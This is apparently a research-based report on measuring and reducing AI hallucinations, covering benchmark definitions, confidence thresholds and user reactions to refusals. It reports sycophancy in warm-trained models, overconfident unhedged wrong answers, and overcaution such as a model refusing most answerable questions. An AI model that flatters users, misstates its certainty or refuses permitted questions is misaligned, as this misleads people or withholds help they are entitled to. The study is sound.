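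*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. The researchers put 22,267 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers to which each model assigned a probability of at least 95%. After post-training, the count was 10 to 35 times as high. In Qwen3-8B, for example, it rose from 50 to 1,768.

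Those multiples overstate the change somewhat, because right answers with high probability also became more common. A fairer measure is the share of high-probability answers that were wrong, which rose from 2.6%–3.9% before post-training to 10.5%–25.6% afterwards. The earlier range is about what we should expect for answers given a probability of 95% or more. The chat format explains only part of the rise. When Huang and colleagues removed it in three pairs of models, the post-trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many high-probability errors as their counterparts.

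Asking again is a poor way to catch these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced one, the model repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. An assistant that gives the same wrong birthday every time looks reliable, and the user doesn't get the warning that conflicting dates would provide.

Researchers need access to the probabilities, so all of these are open models, and most are small. The evidence on leading commercial models is less direct. In their February 2026 tests, Kalai and colleagues told the four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. All four still answered wrongly so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question, so overconfidence had evidently not disappeared with scale.

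### Training an assistant to be warm

Many developers also give their assistants a friendly personality. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether that choice affects accuracy. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

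The warm versions made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract. It reached 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief. Most models identify the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer one may call coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

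As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better, so the training procedure alone did not seem to be the cause. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), a later study, disputes this explanation. Shi and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also trained a control version on the original replies, with no change of tone, which Ibrahim and colleagues had not done. This control lost about as much reliability as the warm version, and sometimes more. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch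 between chatty training conversations and factual test questions.

Their objection is serious for small models but weaker for larger ones, because the larger cold models in the Oxford study stayed about as accurate despite learning from the same conversations. Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth does harm. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout, without any training, cut its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. When they trained models on data that matched the test tasks, most of the losses disappeared, but scores on a test of honesty under pressure still fell in all three warm versions. The risk from warmth seems to depend on the model and on how the developer makes it warm.

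Instructions to be warm only about emotional matters and direct about facts avoided the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini achieved its best trivia score with these instructions. Developers can therefore make an assistant warm without making it unreliable.

This matters most for companion products such as Replika and Character.ai, which are designed for friendship or romance. Their users are especially likely to mention sadness or share a mistaken belief along with a question, and the Oxford study found the largest effects with questions like these. General assistants face the same problem when a frightened person asks about a symptom. Standard tests can miss it, since all the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. How often it happens in real products is unknown, because both studies used test questions with emotional remarks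 added.

### How often assistants flag a wrong answer

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) counted the hedges that models produce unprompted. Most studies of confidence instead ask the model how sure it is, which few users do. The study put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version with the key reference missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters then scored the answers for correctness and wording.

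Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% used emphatic words such as "definitely", and most of the rest were plain statements, the style that raters favoured in the older preference data. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but they were only a weak sign of error. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time.

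A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the question is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of these questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged these wrong answers only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated the assumption behind the answer.

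The 75.3% figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and they counted statements with mild qualifiers such as "likely" as unhedged. They also used the lowest reasoning settings and tested no commercial assistants. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, since many of the items came from a collection designed to make models fail.

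### What the probabilities indicate and what the words convey

A model's wording can be less informative than its internal state. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two by showing each model a question with one of its four possible answers at a time. They asked the model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Separately, they asked for its confidence and recorded the percentage it wrote.

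Calibration error was higher for the written percentages than for the internal probabilities even before post-training, and post-training increased both. In the pretrained models, the error averaged 10 points for the internal probabilities and 39 points for the written percentages. In the post-trained models, the averages were 29 and 61 points. A model that wrote "100%" every time would have had an error of 75 points, because three of the four answers shown were wrong.

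The models were also more confident in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own than when it came from the user. The difference averaged 16 points for the internal probabilities and 18 for the written percentages. A user who asks "How sure are you?" is asking the model to rate its own answer, which is the less favourable condition. The detector that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity showed that useful information survives there. A company that runs its own model can read that activity, but a user of the assistant sees only the text.

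## Measuring how often an assistant is wrong

Two testers can report very different error rates for the same model because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. One may divide by all the questions asked, and another by only those the model chose to answer. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's widely quoted "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

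### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a 2020 case from the Privy Council, a court in London. Every question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Artificial Analysis aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and tried them on models from several companies to keep the test hard.

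The model gets no search or other tools. It is told to give only the answer, and that if it doesn't know or needs more context, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. For this question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the answer counts as not attempted. The same grade applies if the model says it doesn't know and then suggests two possible names, so an openly uncertain guess isn't penalized.

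Artificial Analysis reports three figures. If a model gives c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and leaves a questions unattempted, then:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the sum altogether. It tells us how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. To find out how many wrong answers a user would get, we have to bring accuracy back in:

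wrong answers per 100 questions = hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

The November 2025 launch results show why this step matters. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, and "high" refers to how much reasoning the model was set to do before answering.

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
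| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |

In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model but still gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but Grok 4 gave about ten fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

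### Current results

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched v1.1 of its test. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The test now has 3,000 questions and a new grading model. Artificial Analysis dropped the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also corrected some questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on v1.1, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

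Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads Artificial Analysis' current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly. It declined or gave a partial answer on the other 9. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, here 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

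Those 12 wrong answers give three error rates: 12% of the questions asked, about 13% of the 91 answers that were plainly right or wrong, and 57% of the questions the model did not answer correctly. A user reading an answer needs something like the 13%, because the assistant has already answered.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 4%. When Google began rolling it out to selected users in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed its gains partly to fewer hallucinations. The three highest accuracy scores on the leaderboard, from 77% to 79%, all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different settings, so Argon's accuracy is at most 77%. It therefore failed to answer at least 23 questions in 100 correctly, and 4% of 23 is about one wrong answer. If it had got none right, 4% of 100 would be four. Argon gives between one and four wrong answers per 100,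 compared with 12 for Claude Fable 5.2, but it also gives fewer right ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

News reports often treat the hallucination rate as the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, without multiplying it by the share the model failed to answer correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that another Google model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The article also lists that model among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, it gave a wrong answer to at most 2.3% of them. This misreading always exaggerates the number of errors, and by far more for an accurate model. A reader who misread Claude Fable 5.2's rate this way would expect 57 wrong answers in 100 rather than 12.

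The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30, which gives a rate of 25%. If further training lets it correctly answer 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10. It makes the same number of errors, but its hallucination rate doubles to 50%. Conversely, a model that can answer very few questions correctly can achieve a low rate by declining nearly everything. This may be how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, reached 8%, the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard.

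### How errors add up in a long answer

Each AA-Omniscience question tests one fact, but an assistant's reply about a tenancy or a medical treatment may contain dozens. If each statement is correct with probability r, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n statements is 1 − rⁿ. With an error rate of 2% per statement, about a third of 20-statement replies would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

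With 50 statements, the chance rises to 64%. To keep it below 5% for an answer of 20 statements, each statement would have to be about 99.7% reliable, or roughly one error in 390 statements. The rate per statement and the rate per answer can therefore differ widely even when both are correct, so a tester should state which one they are reporting.

Real errors are seldom independent. An assistant that mistakes one medicine for another will probably also get the dose, side effects and interactions wrong. The average number of errors per answer stays at 0.4 in this example, but the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. The share of answers with any error is therefore likely to be below one-third, though the answers that do contain errors are likely to be more damaging than if errors were independent.

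### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

People rarely ask an assistant specialist questions, such as what the heating value of coal coke is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions, more than half of which include an image, form 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture. The researchers, all at Google, asked 18 models each question six times, without any tools. They used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it were asked each of the four questions in a group four times.

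The last column of the table below shows what that figure would be if every try had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

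These models score within seven percentage points of one another on a single try, but almost 30 points apart when they have to be right every time. The scores for being right every time are still much higher than they would be if errors were independent, because models tend to fail the same questions again. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

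Four people answered each of the original questions in the final test and were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed, so a user who photographs a bill or a medicine label can't trust the answer just because the question looks simple.

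These figures do not measure how often assistants fail in daily life. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in their trial panel had answered it wrong at least once, which makes the test harder than a random sample of simple requests. They also counted refusals as failures. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

### How the wording of a question changes the rate

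Small changes to a question can determine whether a model gets it right. Kelly and colleagues tested models on groups of four variants of a question. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three a total of only 11 times. A tester who had used only one of those three would have concluded that nearly every model could do the task. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

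Users also leave out information that an assistant needs. Watson and colleagues (2026), cited by Sadi and colleagues, analysed 369,837 real queries and found more hallucination when a query lacked information or had deeply nested clauses. This may be because vague queries concern harder subjects. Sadi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions with and without the key reference. Models answered both versions in 469 cases. Removing the reference turned a right answer into a wrong one in 97 of these cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 20.

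Their results also show how the choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. When the reference was missing, a larger share of the models' answers were wrong. But as a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models often asked for clarification or declined to answer instead. Right answers fell much further, from 59.9% to 31.8%. Reporting only the fall in wrong answers would make vague questions look safer than clear ones.

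Error rates also vary by subject. The five models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was more than 20 points for every model.

### How a measurement goes wrong

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall without search. Its error rates do not apply directly to the many assistants that can search, because search prevents some errors and introduces others. Recall still matters for these assistants, because a model has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

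**Unrepresentative questions.** Both tests are deliberately weighted towards questions that models often get wrong, so neither gives the error rate for ordinary requests. AA-Omniscience was also entirely in English at launch, with many sources from the United States and Britain. An average over subjects can also hide differences between them. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model on law, GPT-5.1 on business and Grok 4 on health.

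**Grading errors.** Most large tests use a model to grade the answers, and its mistakes matter most when the true error rate is low. Suppose an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and the grader marks 1% of its right answers as wrong. The measured error rate is then about 3%, and about a third of the reported errors are actually right answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded several of its grading models in August, scores on its combined index rose slightly as a result. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the failures in their test, and it judged that about 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly correct. The review did not cover answers the grader had accepted, so it could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

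Human graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they may be applying the same wrong rule. Sadi and colleagues had two people score the answers, and they agreed on correctness more than 92% of the time. Yet both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, against the study's rules. After releasing figures based on the original labels, the researchers reclassified 247 of the 1,420 factual replies as abstentions.

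**Old models and different settings.** A published score is of little use without the date, the exact model and the setting. In November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to be right on AA-Omniscience. That is no longer a good description of today's models, the best of which gives more than six right answers for every wrong one on a test without the easiest questions. Model names can also be misleading. During the work on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Results also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of cases with reasoning kept to a minimum, compared with 44.7% at its high setting.

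### Measuring an assistant on its users' own questions

A fixed set of questions never quite matches what an assistant's users ask, and developers can train a model to do well on it. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign of such training so far.

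Asking users to rate the answers is easy, but it measures how reliable the answers seem, not whether they are true. A user who believes an invented figure will give it a good rating. In the study behind *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, 193 people wrote their own prompts and rated the replies on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.18 for the ease of verifying sources. The study was meant to measure only how reliable the replies seemed, and nobody checked whether they were true.

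To measure an assistant's error rate, a developer has to check a random sample of its answers to real requests, because conversations that users complained about contain only the errors they noticed. For long replies, it helps to check each statement separately, as an automated method called FActScore does by comparing statements with a reference collection. This method needs a suitable reference, and much open-ended advice has none. Replies that ask for clarification need their own category, and a person should recheck some of the answers marked right as well as some marked wrong. The developer can then report wrong answers as a share of all requests and as a share of the requests answered, along with how often the assistant declined.

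The sample size limits how precisely a tester can estimate the error rate. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen answers are wrong, the true rate probably lies between 7% and 20%. If 360 of 3,000 are wrong, it probably lies between 11% and 13%. If none of 100 answers is wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A tester would need about 300 answers without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

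## Deciding when the assistant should answer, hedge or decline

Whether an assistant should answer, hedge or decline depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Declining every question would prevent hallucinations but make the assistant useless. An assistant that always answered would help with many questions and mislead people on the rest.

### The confidence threshold

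Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a declined question is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, the average value of answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats declining when this value is above zero, which happens when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the same formula and cite work from 1970 on penalising errors to control how often a system abstains.

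For a restaurant tip, L might be 0.25, because a disappointing dinner harms the user only a quarter as much as a good one benefits them. The threshold is then 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. For a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together, L might be 99, which gives a threshold of 99%. An assistant that is 70% sure should offer the restaurant tip, because the average value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.6. It should not answer the medicine question, because the average value is 0.7 − 0.3 × 99 = −29.

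L is also the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. Plain accuracy sets L to 0, so any guess is worth making. The net score in AA-Omniscience sets L to 1, so a guess is worth making when it is more likely right than wrong.

The harm a mistake can do depends on the answer given as well as the subject. A user could be injured if an assistant wrongly says that two medicines are safe together, whereas an unnecessary referral to a pharmacist only takes a phone call. An assistant that is 70% sure the medicines are safe should therefore recommend asking a pharmacist.

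The formula also assumes that declining does no harm, which isn't true for users with nobody else to ask. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a legal complaint. A friend who has only watched a lot of lawyer shows should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. If declining does the user harm d, the threshold falls to (L − d) ÷ (1 + L). When L is 9, a d of 2 lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%.

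To apply any of this, a developer needs a realistic value for p, but the confidence that assistants state tends to be too high. The developer can correct for this by checking a sample of answers and finding the stated confidence above which enough of them are right. For example, if only the answers given at 97% confidence or more are right nine times in ten, 97% is the cutoff to use for a 90% threshold. A 99% threshold is much harder to verify, because measuring a 1% error rate takes hundreds of checked answers.

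### When a cautious model beats a more knowledgeable one

The same reasoning helps in choosing between models. The knowledgeable model gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The cautious model overtakes it when L exceeds

(difference in right answers) ÷ (difference in wrong answers)

On the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious. It gives about one or two wrong answers per 100 questions, and its accuracy is probably between 45% and 65%. Voss reported 45% as a minimum. The 65% limit follows from the net scores (percentage correct minus percentage wrong), because Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places and the third has a score of 64, so Carbon's score can be no higher than that. The estimate of wrong answers combines this accuracy range with Carbon's hallucination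 rate, which is the share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly that it gets wrong rather than declines. That rate is about 4%.

If Carbon's accuracy is 45%, it overtakes Claude Fable 5.2 at an L of about 3.4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 77%. If its accuracy is 65%, it overtakes at an L of about 1.3, or a threshold of 57%.

For restaurant tips, Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice, with 76 points per 100 questions against at most 65 for Carbon. At an L of 99, Carbon does far better, scoring between −74 and −173 against about −1,100 for Claude Fable 5.2, but a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. The test's questions are unusually hard, so these totals don't carry over to everyday questions about medicines. Still, a developer can't meet a 99% threshold just by picking the most cautious model available.

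New versions of a model can also shift this balance. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) September test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. Based on the published hallucination rates, wrong answers also rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The two models tie at an L of 1, but the older one was the better choice for questions where a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

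### Telling a model what a mistake costs

A model can't apply a threshold it hasn't been given, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question comes with the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They tried this in their February 2026 SimpleQA experiment with four leading models.

They first gave the models the questions alone, with and without the consistency check. In this check, a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. They then repeated both versions with a scoring rule attached to each question. The rule gave abstaining 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentives as a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. When abstaining earned no credit, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

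The table shows the average score per question before and after adding the check.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
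| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other three models' scores.

The check also helped when the models didn't know about the penalty, so a developer can benefit from it without telling the model the scoring rule. Stating the rule helped separately, because the models adjusted to it. With a penalty of 1 and no check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the rule was unstated and 0.22 when it was stated. Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining questions that it could sometimes answer, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

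At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the rule. This means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the rule would avoid a negative score, because each answer it gave would add to its score on average. The models generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough to keep their scores from falling below zero.

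Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but the models may also have applied the rule poorly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The consistency check partly corrects the problem. When the rule was unstated, Gemini gave 71 right and 28 wrong answers per 100, which would score −13 at a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer. With the check, it gave 61 right and 9 wrong, which would score +34 at the same penalty but −20 at a penalty of 9.

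Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers in ordinary use, so the assistant has to infer the stakes or its developer has to specify them in advance. For example, a developer could instruct the model to give a drug dose only when it is at least 95% confident, but to guess freely about films.

Kalai and colleagues also want the main leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses, and one has moved in this direction. The combined index from Artificial Analysis now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, measured as one minus the hallucination rate. This isn't equivalent to a fixed penalty, because an extra correct answer can lower the score. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise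 from about 57% to 60%, and its index score would fall slightly. A net score with a stated L avoids this problem.

### Instructions and training that reward abstention

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, prompts the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. The instructions describe a scoring scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70% confident. They also list five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

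Zong and colleagues tested the method on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Whenever a model declined to answer, they made it guess anyway to see whether the answer it withheld was right. The figures below come from their published rates for GPT-5 mini. The "confidence cutoff" keeps only the answers in which the model stated the most confidence, and keeps the same number of answers as I-CALM gives.

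| GPT-5 mini, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | 1% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 23 | 6 | 71 | 53% |
| Confidence cutoff | 38 | 18 | 44 | 18% |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 19% |

I-CALM removed more than half of the wrong answers and kept about four-fifths of the right ones. But only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, below the 70% that its scoring rule requires. Under that rule, it scored about 34 points per 100 questions, while always replying "I don't know" would have scored 40 and the plain instruction to admit uncertainty scored about 45. As in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the model became more cautious, but not as cautious as the announced scoring rule required.

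The plain instruction's weakness is that its effect varies enormously between models. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 0.2%. I-CALM was steadier. Zong and colleagues measured how well each method withheld wrong answers while keeping right ones, and I-CALM beat the best comparable method by an average of 28.7% across the three models, although the simple confidence cutoff did slightly better on GPT-5 mini. When they removed parts of the instructions, they found that the payoff for abstaining mattered most and that asking for a confidence figure prevented blanket refusals.

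Instructions don't change the model itself, but research in 2025 built similar incentives into post-training through rewards for truthfulness and calibration. The simplest truthfulness reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Unlike a reward for accuracy alone, it scores a wrong answer below "I don't know". One drawback is that it sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% in every subject. Another is that a model that gets most of the training questions wrong can raise its reward by declining them all, so the developer has to choose questions that it can often answer.

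A calibration reward asks for a confidence q with each answer and scores the two together. A common form gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between that result and q. A model with a probability p of being right earns on average

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.49 if it states 70% confidence and only 0.40 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. It never gains by declining, because p² is never below zero, so the assistant's software has to decide when to decline by comparing the stated confidence with a threshold. One model can therefore handle both restaurant tips and drug interactions, with a separate threshold for each.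 Both kinds of reward need questions whose answers a program can check, and many requests for advice have no such answer.

### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of the consistency check is that it withholds some right answers. With Gemini 3 Pro, it withheld 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 10 ÷ 19, or about half, of the benefit from a right one. For the other three models, the break-even point was between about 0.2 and 0.4. For restaurant tips, at an L of 0.25, the check would do more harm than good with most of the models. For anything serious, it is clearly worthwhile.

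Some models are far too cautious. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called HalluLens, in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on one task when it answered. It would have ranked first on errors alone, but it refused 56.77% of the questions that had an answer.

Caution can also take extra computation. The consistency check replaces one request to the model with three, two for the answers and one to compare them. The instructions for running Kalai and colleagues' code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list a total cost of $2,778.56, including $826.18 for Gemini 3 Pro and $154.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question under five sets of instructions, so a checked answer cost about 4 cents with Gemini and less than 1 cent with Claude. That is a trivial amount for a question about medicines, but checking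 every message would be expensive for a service with a billion users. An assistant could keep the cost down by running the check only when the stakes are high.

### How users react to a declined answer

In an experiment published in September 2026, Nahar and colleagues tested how users feel about refusals. They showed 599 US adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers prepared in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinations. Other groups saw refusals in place of two or four of the answers. Some refusals consisted only of the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also included a reason, either that the assistant had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

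Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers, which scored about 0.75 points higher than hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals, which scored about 1.9 points below the average for both kinds of answer. Participants rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers, so they seem to have valued getting a definite answer even when they had some doubts about it. A developer who uses ratings like these in post-training will therefore teach the model to guess.

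When refusals were rare, explaining them raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four of 18 replies were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could have been chance. Participants also thought the assistant's other answers were no more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused.

After all 18 questions, participants rated the assistant as a whole on 13 items, including trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. These people were also worse at telling true answers from hallucinations, so they are the users a guess is most likely to mislead.

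The refusals in this experiment were less useful than a good assistant's would be, because they replaced true answers and hallucinations in equal numbers. An assistant with a sensible threshold would withhold mostly wrong answers. Participants also had nothing at stake, and someone who had once acted on a false answer about a visa might feel differently about "I'm unable to answer".

### Whether caution would drive customers away

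Wei Xing argued in 2025 that consumers would abandon an assistant that often declined to answer. If so, a company that made its assistant more honest would lose users to rivals whose assistants kept guessing, and those users would be no better informed.

Some of the evidence supports Xing. People dislike individual refusals even more than hallucinations, and they put up with errors. Most of the regular users Warren and colleagues surveyed had recently received false information from a chatbot but still used chatbots. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower with two explained refusals (3.21) than with none (3.38).

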